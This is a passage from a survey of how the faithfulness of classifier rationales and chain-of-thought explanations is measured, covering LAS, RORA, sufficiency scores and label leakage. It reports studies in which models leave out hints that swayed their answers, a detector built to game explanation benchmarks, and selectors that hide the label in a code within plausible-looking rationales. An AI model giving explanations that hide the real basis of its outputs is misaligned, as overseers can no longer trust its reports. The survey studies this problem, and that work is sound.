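| Nonleaking | 2 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |

Overall, the rationales increase the observer's correct predictions from seven to nine, a gain of 0.20. But LAS is (0.375 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.0625, because only rationales that revealed the label helped, and one of the others misled the observer.

The next table shows the main results, in percentage points, for CoS-E's commonsense questions and e-SNLI's sentence pairs. "Observer accuracy" is the share of labels the observer predicted correctly from the input and rationale together.

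| Source of the rationales | Observer accuracy, CoS-E | LAS, CoS-E | LAS, e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.11 | 14.73 | 4.31 |
| Joint model that writes a rationale for its chosen label | 92.31 | −1.31 | 4.34 |
| Joint model that writes a rationale from the input alone | 81.05 | −7.07 | −15.83 |
| IR→O, one rationale per question | 82.21 | 3.76 | 0.55 |
| IR→O, one rationale for each possible label | 88.53 | 10.32 | 6.74 |

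On CoS-E, the joint model that explained its chosen label helped the observer more than human explanations did by the simple measure, but its LAS was slightly negative. The model with the highest LAS wrote an argument for every possible answer, and a classifier then chose an answer using the question and the arguments. Neither IR→O model was more accurate than a classifier without rationales. The one with a single rationale per question answered 66.7% of questions correctly, compared with 68.8% without rationales, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

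Exact LAS values deserve little weight. The score counts leaking and non-leaking rationales equally as groups, however small one group is. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 85% of the human rationales in CoS-E and 97% of those in e-SNLI leak, so about 3% of the cases determine half of the e-SNLI score for human rationales. The joint model scored −1.31 with one random starting point, and 0.32 and 6.33 with two others. Replacing T5 with another observer lowered the score for human rationales on e-SNLI from 4.31 to −1.09.

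This definition of leakage is also broad enough that the rationale about the boring story and slow ending would count as leaking, because anyone could guess "negative" from it, even though it gives a proper reason. Hase and colleagues do not treat leakage as a fault in itself. Crowd workers tended to rate leaking rationales higher. Whether the observer could guess the label from the rationale alone predicted their ratings better than whether it could guess it from the input and rationale together.

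If every rationale leaks, there is no nonleaking group and LAS has no value. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, therefore tried to discount the leaking words instead of sorting whole rationales into groups. Their method has three steps:

1. A small model learns to predict the label from the rationale alone. It is too simple to follow an argument, so the words it relies on are probably the ones that give the label away.
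2. A text generator rewrites those words once for each possible label, while most of the rationale stays the same.
3. An evaluation model learns to predict the correct label from the input and each version of the rationale. A penalty in its loss discourages it from relying on anything that differs between versions.

The score is the average of log p(y | x, r) − log p₀(y | x), where p is the evaluation model's probability for the correct label and p₀ is the probability from a similar model that receives no rationale.

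The researchers tested this on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that require several facts. For the question of whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the human rationale is that he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. The researchers also made rationales that only stated the answer or turned the question into a statement. The table compares their score with the same calculation without the three steps, and with the measure that Wiegreffe and colleagues used for rationale quality, which *REV* (2022) describes as not accounting for leakage.

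| Rationale | RORA | Without the three steps | Wiegreffe and colleagues' measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human facts | 0.115 | 0.121 | 0.138 |
| Human facts and "The answer is True" | 0.119 | 0.673 | 0.406 |
| Question turned into a statement | 0.043 | 0.505 | 0.376 |
| "The answer is True" alone | 0.038 | 0.673 | 0.406 |

With two equally likely labels, a rationale can add at most log 2 (about 0.69 nats) of information about the label. Without RORA's three steps, a rationale that only states the answer comes close to this maximum. RORA scores such a rationale near zero, and it scores the human-written facts about the same with or without the answer. Its scores also agreed moderately with people's judgments of how much new information a rationale contained (correlation 0.36, compared with 0.05 for the measure from *REV*). Rationales from GPT-4 scored 0.283, well above the human-written facts,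 which don't spell out the reasoning that connects them.

RORA and LAS both measure what a separate model can learn from a rationale. A post-hoc rationale can score well on either, even though it did not affect the decision. To find out whether a classifier uses its rationale, researchers have to change the rationale and run that classifier again.

### Changing the rationale and checking the label

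Lanham and colleagues introduced several such tests for chain-of-thought reasoning. Suppose a model reasons about the example review in three sentences: "The reviewer likes the actors. The story is boring and the ending is slow. These faults outweigh the praise." The tests would change this text as follows:

| Test | Change to the reasoning | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Shorten | Keep only "The reviewer likes the actors" | Whether the later steps affect the label |
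| Corrupt | Change "boring" to "gripping" and let the model continue from there | Whether the label follows the stated facts |
| Paraphrase | Express the same reasons in other words | Whether the label depends on wording rather than meaning |
| Replace | Put a row of dots in place of the text | Whether the label needs the content at all |

The researchers ran the tests on eight sets of multiple-choice questions with a 175-billion-parameter model. Removing all the reasoning changed more than 60% of the answers to algebra problems but less than 10% of the answers on three sets of science questions. In one algebra problem, the model's answer evidently depended on the written calculation. The problem asked what share of a population owned at least four televisions, given that 30% owned at least one and 24% of those owned at least four. The right answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24%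 to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the choices, and picked 4.67%.

How much the answers depended on the reasoning had little to do with how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on it more than in any other task except algebra. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots brought no gain in accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning did not come just from the extra computation. Paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original, which is evidence against the wording containing a hidden code. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their reasoning.

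These results are from 2023. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 16 newer models on short film-review texts. They removed one sentence at a time from the models' reasoning and checked whether the label changed. They also tried each sentence on its own. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Sentences whose removal changed the label | Sentences that gave the same label on their own |
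|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 91.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% |

For a sixth model, o4-mini, removing a sentence changed the label 88.3% of the time, which Basu and Chakraborty take as evidence of genuine reasoning. But when given only a single sentence, o4-mini produced its original label just 1.6% of the time, although guessing between two labels should match it about half the time. Many of the altered prompts probably produced no readable label, which the test would count as a change.

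Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning like GPT-5.4's "decorative", but a label that stays the same after one sentence is removed doesn't establish that. For the review "very, very slow", GPT-5.4 wrote several sentences that all pointed to "negative", and each was enough on its own. Removing one of them can't show whether the model relied on them together, just as deleting "dull" can't when "drags" remains. Basu and Chakraborty reject this explanation because they say a rate of 0.1% would require about 1,000 independent lines of reasoning, but two interchangeable sentences are enough to keep the label the same when either is removed.

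The researchers also wrote reviews with conflicting evidence, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. For Claude Opus, removing a sentence of the reasoning changed 35% of these labels, compared with 3% for reviews with a single clue. The rate rose from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 18% to 30% for GPT-OSS-120B. Models may rely more on written reasoning when they have to weigh one point against another. The sentences are also less interchangeable in such cases, so the test can detect reliance that it would otherwise miss. Prompting DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason more carefully, by explaining why each step was necessary, raised the rate only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

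Replacing the whole rationale avoids the problem of redundant sentences. If the label stays the same, the model did not need the rationale's content to produce it. The rationale could still accurately describe the model's reasoning, because the model may have weighed the same points while reading the review. Lanham and colleagues also note that reasoning written after the conclusion is settled can still be faithful.

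If altering a rationale changes the label, something in the altered text mattered, but it may not have been the stated reason. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) kept the correct reasoning for math problems but ended it with a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave that wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases. The rate was 30% for a 14-billion-parameter model and about 1% for one with 32 billion. In a related test, putting errors into the last third of the reasoning lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 76 percentage points. After Garcia removed only the line stating the answer, the same kind of errors lowered accuracy by 4 points.

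Most of these experiments used math, but classification rationales also often end by stating the answer, as in "so the review is negative". A small classifier might copy that last word, and a corruption test would then seem to show that it followed the reasons. Changing only the last word to "positive" would distinguish copying the label from following the reasons. Garcia also recommends checking how well the model does without any reasoning. If it does equally well, its resistance to corrupted reasoning may only mean that it can answer from the question alone.

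### Influences that the rationale leaves out

Other tests change the input and check whether the reasoning mentions the change. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) added features to prompts to bias models toward particular answers. According to the summary in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the models justified the resulting answers without acknowledging the bias. The same summary reports that later models, trained by reinforcement learning to reason, mentioned their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time.

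*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) repeated this kind of test on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One hint said that a Stanford professor favored a particular answer. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning failed to mention the hint at least 80% of the time. The researchers then replaced the reasoning in these cases with three dots and left the hint in place. More than 20% of the answers changed again in many settings, and 60% did in one. The reasoning had therefore affected the answers even though it left out the hint.

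Some omissions may occur because one short explanation can't include everything. When one model wrote 16 explanations per question instead of one, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90%. But extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in formatting or metadata. A missing hint shows that the rationale is incomplete, but not whether the model used the rest of it.

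*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) applies the same idea to hate speech classification. It used 421 sentence templates, each filled in with seven groups, so that only the group changed. Four language models gave each sentence a label and a rationale, and all four were more than 95% accurate on the full benchmark, averaged over hateful and harmless cases. But one, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other groups. In 22 of the 30 templates where it did so, its rationale described the statement about women as personal or as not targeting a group, while at least one rationale for another group cited that group's protected status. For instance, the models took "like you" to mean a specific individual in a statement about women but saw an attack on the whole group in the same statement about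 trans people, so the wording can't explain the difference.

Wang and Song then added the benchmark's definition of hate speech to every prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the gap for women remained. The addition also led one model to start missing hateful statements about immigrants, whom the definition does not list.

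## When the rationale is not enough to support the label

A classifier can rely entirely on its rationale and still choose the wrong label, because the rationale may leave out something the decision requires. Researchers usually look for such gaps with the sufficiency score, which measures how much the label's probability drops when the classifier receives only the rationale. But the probability can also drop sharply when the rationale contains everything a person would need, if the classifier handles short excerpts badly.

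*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) gives an example of each problem. In the first, a classifier checks the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The human rationale omits the album's title, so it doesn't show which album the release date belongs to, and the label's probability falls by 0.995. In the second, the premise describes a man who "sits" on a couch, and the hypothesis is that he is "laying" down. These two highlighted words are enough for a person to see the contradiction, yet the probability falls by 0.998. Carton and colleagues blame the first drop on the annotator and the second on the classifier, which had not learned that a man who is sitting is not lying down.

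### Explanations that rely on the question

Written explanations often leave out what their readers already know. Wiegreffe and colleagues measured how much this omission hurts performance by comparing T5 models that received only human explanations (R→O) with models that also received the original input (IR→O). Both training and testing used human explanations, so badly generated ones cannot account for the differences. The last column gives results for a model that received no explanation.

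| Dataset | Explanation alone | Input and explanation | Input alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 97.67% | 98.72% | 90.95% |
| CoS-E 1.0 | 84.84% | 90.42% | 69.16% |
| CoS-E 1.11 | 68.63% | 80.84% | 61.75% |

In the hamburger example, a classifier given only "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" has to choose between "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" without the question, which could have been about people's aims, the taste of the food or its effects. It can pick "have fun" because this resembles "a good time", but other explanations may not resemble the correct answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues attribute the small gap on e-SNLI to its instructions, which asked for self-contained explanations.

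Missing information probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A model that also receives the question can answer some questions without the explanation, as the last column suggests. The explanations also do well on their own partly because many of them contain the answer.

An explanation can fail this test and still be good, since people normally write explanations for someone who has read the question. The missing context is a problem mainly for the ante-hoc setup. The only way to supply it there is to show the classifier the question, which removes the setup's guarantee.

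### How human highlights score

Highlights have the same problem when annotators skip words that matter. Carton and colleagues scored human highlights on six datasets, using four classifiers ranging from logistic regression to RoBERTa. Each score is 1 minus the loss, with any gain counted as no loss, so the best possible score is 1. With RoBERTa, human highlights averaged 0.77 on e-SNLI and 0.85 on MultiRC.

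RoBERTa was the most accurate classifier on all six datasets, but on five of them, human highlights had lower sufficiency with RoBERTa than with the simpler logistic regression or random forest models. Switching to a more accurate classifier can therefore lower the sufficiency score of the same highlights.

The type of task explains some of the differences between datasets. When the researchers deleted random words from the highlights, sufficiency fell slowly for film reviews, SST sentences and Wikipedia comments containing personal attacks. These highlights repeat the same point, so one complaint about a film, for example, can replace another. Sufficiency fell quickly for e-SNLI and MultiRC because the highlighted words depend on each other, so "sits", for example, is of little use without "laying".

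Some high scores are misleading too. The annotators of the Wikipedia comments highlighted personal attacks, so harmless comments have few highlights or none. For one friendly comment with no highlights, the empty rationale had a sufficiency of 0.971, because the classifier treats an empty text as harmless. Carton and colleagues correct for this by comparing the rationale with an empty text:

adjusted sufficiency = (p(r) − p(∅)) / (p(x) − p(∅))

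where p(∅) is the probability that the label gets when there is no text at all. Suppose a classifier gives "negative" 0.95 for the full example review and 0.90 for the rationale. If it gives 0.50 for an empty text, the rationale recovers 0.40 of the missing 0.45, and the adjusted score is 0.89. If it leans so strongly toward "negative" that an empty text gets 0.85, the rationale recovers only 0.05 of 0.10, and the score is 0.50. After this correction, the rationales for harmless comments scored barely better than an empty text.

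Probability can fall without a loss of accuracy. On MultiRC, RoBERTa judged more answers correctly from the human highlights than from the full passages. On SST, the sufficiency score was nearly identical, but accuracy dropped. *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) reports a similar gain on MultiRC for BERT, which got 74% right from the highlights and 68% from the full text. In one passage, Susan has five friends and calls all of them. A model that selected its own words missed the number and wrongly rejected the answer "5", but accepted it when given the human highlights.

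BERT was wrong on the other 26% of the items when it had only the highlights. It would have got 27% of those right with the full passages, so the highlights turned a correct judgment into a wrong one in about 7% of all cases. When the researchers removed about 40% of the highlighted words, BERT no longer did better with the highlights than with the full text. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm, which is a reason to be wary of very short rationales.

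Specialists' highlights were shorter still in *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025), averaging 14 words, or about 4% of a pathology report. The task was to identify from the report where a cancer began. A model trained only on the highlights was 80.1% accurate, compared with 88.5% for one trained on full reports and 88.1% for one trained on reports without the highlighted words. The highlights evidently left out a lot of useful evidence. However, the researchers tested all three models on full reports, which were about 40 times as long as the average highlight, so some of the first model's errors may come from its unfamiliarity with long texts.

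### Fragments unlike the training data

The usual sufficiency test has the opposite mismatch, since the classifier trains on full texts and then labels fragments. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that the resulting scores partly reflect accidents of training. Their example is a BERT model trained to label single words as positive or negative. To measure the importance of a word such as "dull", an explainer replaces it with a placeholder that never appeared in the training for this task.

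Suppose two training runs start from different random weights, and both resulting models give "negative" a probability of 0.95 for "dull". For the placeholder, one model might give 0.90 and the other 0.20. The importance of "dull", which is the difference between the two probabilities, would be 0.05 in the first model and 0.75 in the second, although both had learned the same thing about the word. The effect is probably smaller for fragments of a review, because they contain real words, but the classifier still has no training examples that show how to treat them.

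How words are removed also matters, and the evidence on the best method conflicts. Hase and colleagues removed random words and found that classifiers generally stayed more accurate when the words were replaced with placeholders than when they were deleted. Carton and colleagues kept only the human highlights in MultiRC and two other datasets and found that deletion worked better than placeholders.

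Hase and colleagues propose training the classifier on fragments too. Each text appears twice in its training batch, once in full and once with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy on full texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points and raised accuracy on reduced texts by up to 22.9 points.

It also changed the faithfulness scores. The table compares LIME with a random search, which tries many random selections of words and keeps the best-scoring one. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

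| Dataset and method | Sufficiency, ordinary training | Sufficiency, training with fragments | Comprehensiveness, ordinary training | Comprehensiveness, training with fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, LIME | 0.200 | 0.271 | 0.822 | 0.753 |
| SNLI, random search | −0.015 | 0.154 | 0.874 | 0.846 |
| BoolQ, LIME | 0.022 | −0.016 | 0.520 | 0.363 |
| BoolQ, random search | −0.006 | −0.025 | 0.558 | 0.316 |

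With ordinary training on SNLI, the random search found fragments that made the classifier slightly more confident than the full sentences did. After training with fragments, even the best ones it found lowered confidence by 0.154 compared with the full sentences. Hase and colleagues explain that unfamiliar fragments can easily push a classifier's confidence close to 0 or 1, which makes good scores easier to find. On BoolQ, however, training with fragments hardly changed sufficiency and mainly affected comprehensiveness.

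However, training with fragments produces a different classifier. The new scores describe that classifier, so they are useful only to someone willing to use it instead of the original.

Training on human highlights instead of random fragments can also make the rationales seem more informative than they are. Carton and colleagues found that accuracy on e-SNLI rose to nearly 100% when BERT had trained on both full texts and human highlights. They suspect that BERT had learned to recognize labels from how annotators highlight for each one. In their view, an ordinary classifier's accuracy tends to understate how much useful information the highlights contain, and the accuracy of one trained on highlights may overstate it.

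A detector like the one Slack and colleagues used against LIME and SHAP can also inflate comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) trained one to distinguish complete texts, rationales and the text left after a rationale is removed. Complete texts go to the original classifier, so its labels and rationales stay the same. The system outputs full confidence in the label for a rationale and none for the remaining text. On film reviews, this raised average comprehensiveness by 0.59 and improved sufficiency by 0.05. Even randomly chosen words reached a comprehensiveness of 0.65, up from 0.01.

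### What a good score predicts

*An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* found that faithfulness scores often rise when a classifier is applied to an unfamiliar kind of text, though they might be expected to fall. The study used the adjusted form of sufficiency, in which higher is better. For a BERT model trained on Yelp reviews, the words with the highest gradient-scaled attention scored 0.32 on other Yelp reviews and 0.45 on SST's film-review sentences.

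But the score for random words rose too, from 0.23 to 0.41, so the method's lead over chance shrank from 0.09 to 0.04. Two other methods, including Input×Gradient, did no better than random words on SST. The study therefore recommends trusting a method on new kinds of text only if it beats a random selection.

The scores were also not very useful for choosing which words to give a FRESH classifier. In the same example, scaled attention had the highest sufficiency of the five methods on SST, but the FRESH classifier trained on its selections had the lowest F1 (59.3, compared with 86.8 for the full-text model). Across 18 pairs of training and test data, only four of the 36 correlations between faithfulness scores and FRESH's F1 were statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because each correlation covered only five methods and so had to be nearly perfect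 to be significant.

In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) expected human highlights with a small sufficiency loss to be easier for a model to identify and more useful for training its attention. They tested four models with 110 to 160 million parameters on six datasets and found no significant link between sufficiency and either outcome. For BERT, the correlation between sufficiency loss and the benefit of attention training was −0.49, in the expected direction, but six datasets are too few to establish it.

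The results for individual texts went against the researchers' expectations. Overall, the models classified the 10% of texts with the largest losses correctly more often than the 10% with the smallest. This is probably partly because the researchers calculated the loss for the correct label. If the probability of that label falls from 0.95 to 0.30, the loss is 0.65, which is possible only if the model strongly favored the correct label when given the full text. If it rises from 0.20 to 0.85, the loss is −0.65, and the model misclassified the full text.

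Kamp and colleagues conclude that a low loss is weak evidence of how informative the highlighted words are. They propose renaming the score "contextual impact", because it measures the effect of the words outside the rationale. That effect depends heavily on the model. The same human highlights mostly had positive losses with BERT, which made them look insufficient, and negative losses with ModernBERT, a newer model of similar size, which made them look more than sufficient.

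Sufficiency also worked poorly as a filter for training data. Metzner and colleagues added highlights to their training reports, keeping only those above a sufficiency threshold on a scale where 1 is best. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.817 slightly lowered macro F1, from 0.586 to 0.580 for one model and from 0.620 to 0.610 for the other. Adding as many new reports as there were highlights worked better (0.611 and 0.625).

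### Enough for the label, but not the reason

Even a perfectly measured sufficiency score could not identify the reason for a label, because many excerpts from the same text may support that label. The full text is always sufficient, and longer rationales tend to have an advantage. On HateXplain, for example, Kamp and colleagues found lower losses when they counted every word that any annotator highlighted than when they counted only the words that all annotators highlighted.

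Jain and colleagues tested sufficiency by having people, instead of the predictor, label the excerpts. They showed each excerpt from 100 film reviews and 100 MultiRC items to three crowd workers. The table gives the accuracy of the majority vote.

| Text shown to the workers | Film reviews | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
| Human rationale | 99% | 87% |
| FRESH, single passage | 92% | 69% |
| Lei and colleagues, single passage | 88% | 57% |
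| Random, single passage | 84% | 65% |
| FRESH, scattered words | 87% | 65% |
| Random, scattered words | 65% | 58% |

People labeled 84% of the film reviews correctly from a random passage. The passages averaged more than 200 words, and most passages of that length contain some opinion. With FRESH's passages, people labeled only eight more reviews in every 100 correctly, so their success is weak evidence that FRESH found the right part of the review. The choice of words mattered more when the words were scattered through the review. People then labeled 87% correctly from FRESH's words and 65% from random ones, because random words rarely form a readable opinion.

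On MultiRC, people did only four points better with FRESH's passages than with random ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They did much better with the human rationales, so the evidence was in the text but was often missing from FRESH's passages.

A classifier can also predict the same label from different parts of a review. When Hsia and colleagues gave a BERT classifier only the 10% of words that an explainer ranked highest in each film review, its average confidence in the original label was 85.8%, compared with 77.7% when they gave it the other 90%. Judged by sufficiency alone, the remaining words would be nearly as good a rationale as the selected ones.

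Comprehensiveness is supposed to catch such cases, but the two scores can conflict. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that they can rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. Suppose a classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 for the example review, and compare two rationales:

| Rationale | Probability from the rationale alone | Probability from the rest | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
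|---|---|---|---|---|
| "plot is dull" | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| "charming, but the plot is dull and the ending drags" | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The short rationale has better sufficiency because it leaves out the compliment, while the long one has better comprehensiveness because removing it from the text leaves no complaints behind. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the setting in which people will use the explanation should justify the choice between such measures. A reader who wants to check the label quickly might prefer the short rationale, but an auditor who needs to know everything the label depended on would do better with the long one.

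## How a selected rationale can leak the label

A selector has to read the whole review to choose its words, and a network that has read the whole review can usually classify it too. The rationale then only has to pass the answer to the predictor, and almost any words can do that. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, describe a simple system of this kind:

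1. An ordinary classifier labels the full text.
2. A selector picks the first word if that label is positive and the first two words if it is negative.
3. A predictor learns to reproduce the classifier's label from the selected words.

The example review is "The cast is charming, but the plot is dull and the ending drags". The hidden classifier labels it negative, so the selector picks "The cast", and the predictor receives two words and outputs "negative". If the classifier had labeled the review positive, the selector would have picked only "The". The system can be as accurate as its hidden classifier. The ante-hoc guarantee still holds because the predictor received only "The cast", but those words aren't the reason for the label.

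Label leakage occurs when a rationale reveals the label through something other than the reason it appears to state. This definition is narrower than the one used in the LAS score, under which a good rationale such as "plot is dull" would also count as leaking.

Users would soon notice that "The cast" is a strange reason, so Zheng and colleagues also describe a version that hides the problem. The selector picks the three most negative words if the hidden label is negative and the three most positive if it is positive, comparing each word's vector with those of known positive and negative words. For the example review, it might pick "dull", "drags" and "but". These words look like a sensible rationale, but the selector would pick the same ones if the hidden classifier had based its negative label on the length of the review.

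One network can then learn to imitate the hidden classifier and the selector together. The finished system has only a selector and a predictor, like the models of Lei and colleagues, so the hidden decision isn't visible in its structure. Zheng and colleagues argue that a flexible selector could also learn this behavior during normal training, without being designed to. It could select "plot is dull" and "ending drags" along with the first one or two words of the review, while the predictor used only those first words.

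### How much a mask can carry

Passing on one of K labels takes log₂ K bits of information, so "positive" or "negative" takes one bit. There are 4,845 ways to select 4 words from a text of 20, which is enough for about 12 bits. Stricter limits on the selection reduce this number, but not to one bit:

| Selection allowed from 20 words | Possible masks | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Any words | 1,048,576 | 20 |
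| Exactly 4 words | 4,845 | 12.2 |
| Exactly 4 consecutive words | 17 | 4.1 |
| One word or none | 21 | 4.4 |

A model that selects at most one word from a 20-word text has 21 possible masks, enough to signal any of 20 topics. This is an upper limit, and a model may use none of this capacity. But it shows that penalizing long or scattered rationales makes them easier to read but cannot prevent leakage.

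The way a system removes unselected words determines how much of the selection pattern reaches the predictor. Many systems replace each unselected word with a placeholder or a vector of zeros, so the predictor's input shows exactly which positions the selector chose. FRESH passes on only the extracted text, which removes most information about position. The number of words is still available, so selecting one word for positive reviews and two for negative ones would still reveal the label. If every rationale must also have the same length, the selector can still encode the label in its choice of words, for example by picking a period from positive reviews and a comma from negative ones.

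### Why training can favor a code

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove that training a selector and a predictor together can reward encoding the label in the selected positions more than choosing a genuine rationale. Their lemma applies when the input fully determines the label, the predictor can see which positions are selected, and the penalty grows with each selected feature (a word or pixel). If there are no more labels than features (K ≤ D), the best possible solution selects at most one feature.

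The proof counts masks. With at most n of D features selected, the number of masks is

C(D, 0) + C(D, 1) + … + C(D, n)

where C(D, i) is the number of ways to choose i features from D. For n = 1, this is 1 + D, which is more than K. The selector can therefore classify the input itself and assign a different mask to each label. A predictor that has learned this code gives the correct label a probability of 1, and no rationale can improve on that. The only remaining way to improve the training objective is to reduce the penalty, so selecting two or more features is never optimal.

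For the thirteen-word example review, the selector could select no words to signal "positive" and only "The" to signal "negative". Selecting "plot is dull" and "ending drags" would use five words and could not improve the prediction.

A second lemma covers uncertain labels, where the mask must encode a probability. Selecting at most two of the thirteen words gives 1 + 13 + 78 = 92 possible masks, enough to encode the probability of "negative" in steps of about one percentage point.

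Jethani and colleagues also found such a code in practice, using 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. A method called L2X, which trains a selector and a predictor together, classified 96.0% of the images correctly from one selected pixel, compared with 97.8% for a model given the full image. The value of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits, but the selector can signal the digit by which pixel it selects. When the researchers evaluated the same selections with a model trained on random sets of pixels, which couldn't have learned the code, accuracy was 11.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

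The result proves that ordinary training can find a code, but the setup favored codes because the researchers chose, for each method, the setting that selected the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within 5% of the full-image model's. Two other methods trained the same way reached about 93% accuracy, and the independent model still reached 50.3% and 56.9% on their selections, so those selections contained some real evidence. The lemma describes the best possible solution, which training may never reach. It also doesn't apply directly to methods that aim for a target length, such as Dai and Goebel's, because their objective doesn't reward shrinking the rationale to one word. A code that meets the target would still satisfy that objective as well as a genuine rationale would.

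### Signals in text classifiers

To test whether real selections from text contain a usable signal, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, trained a separate network to predict each model's label from its mask alone. For the example review, that network would receive 0000001110011 and none of the words. The table shows the network's accuracy in percent. Elec consists of reviews of electronics, and the task in 20News is to sort messages into 20 topics. Gaps mark models that the researchers could not train successfully.

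| Dataset | Chance | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (two labels) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.22 |
| AGNews | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.35 |
| IMDB | 50.0 | 69.11 | – | 54.23 |
| Evidence Inference | 33.33 | 33.45 | – | 38.88 |
| 20News | 5.0 | – | 9.45 | 11.11 |
| Elec | 50.0 | 60.75 | – | 58.38 |

The masks nearly always revealed something about the label. But Jacovi and Goldberg stress that this doesn't prove the predictors used the signal, only that nothing guarantees they didn't. A genuine selector could produce the same signal if, for example, sports reports tend to give the result in the first sentence and business reports tend to put the key facts later. A mask also has one digit for every word, so it reveals the length of the text, which may differ between topics. In FRESH, the predictor never receives the zeros, so it could not have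 used most of the information in the mask.

Jacovi and Goldberg also tried to predict the labels from simple counts. They counted commas, periods, dashes and a few other characters in each rationale, along with its capital letters and length. On AGNews, these counts predicted 46.83% of the labels for the Lei model, 47.69% for Bastings and colleagues' model and 43.29% for FRESH. The same counts from the full texts predicted 41.39%. Counts from the rationales gave better predictions than counts from the full texts in all nine comparisons, by 0.75 to 6.6 points.

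So selection makes these surface features more informative, but that too could happen without a code. If company names are good evidence for the topic "business", a selector that picks them will also pass on more capital letters. For the two models trained end to end, the mask predicted AGNews labels about as well as counts of punctuation, capital letters and words in the full text of a news item.

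Jacovi and Goldberg call a rationale that carries information in a way its readers wouldn't expect a "Trojan explanation". The information may be in the positions of the selected words or in an arbitrary mapping from words to labels, such as commas for one label and periods for another. It may also be in the absence of certain words. For example, a hate speech classifier could label a post harmless whenever the selector passes on nothing hateful. The label would then depend on the selector having found nothing hateful, and the highlighted words would be irrelevant.

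### Selections that stop making sense

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, call this problem "degeneration". In their toy example, the selector picks the first word of a text for one label and the last word for the other. The rationale is as short as possible and always sufficient for the predictor, so it meets both of Lei and colleagues' requirements but explains nothing.

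To find out whether the Lei model leaks the label through its choice of words, Yu and colleagues trained it on remarks about the appearance of beers. They penalized rationales that contained more than 20% of the words or more than three separate pieces. The model tended to select colors. From a positive remark that praised a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", it took only "dark-brown/black color". From a negative one, it took "really cloudy lots", "yellow", "no" and "no", but left out "looks pretty gross". Yu and colleagues think the selector had divided the color words into two groups and used one for each label. Accuracy on new reviews was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a model given the full text, which suggests that such a code works less well outside the training data.

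These examples are suggestive but not conclusive. Reviewers may prefer dark beers to yellow ones, which would make color weak but real evidence. "Really cloudy" is also a legitimate complaint about a beer's appearance.

Their other experiment is more convincing. They also gave the selector the label that a classifier had predicted from the full text. This was meant to help the selector find suitable words, but it also let the selector pass on the label through its choice of words. They then trained another classifier on the words that each selector had left out. The rationales averaged eight words, and a model given the full text was 87.1% accurate.

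| Selector | Accuracy from the rationale | Accuracy from the other words |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Lei and colleagues | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Selector that receives the predicted label | 87.0% | 85.8% |

The rationales from the selector that received the label were almost as good for classification as the full text. But removing them left the rest of the text slightly more informative than removing words at random did. If the rationales had contained the main evidence, the remaining words should have become much less informative, as they did with the Lei model. The rationales therefore probably worked mostly as a code for the label, and this code also worked on new reviews. In one example, the selector picked ". looks", "no" and "no".

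In a related experiment on full beer reviews, giving the selector the label raised accuracy from 82.05% to 87.10%, but the share of selected words that matched human highlights fell from 86.14% to 68.37%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen an improvement.

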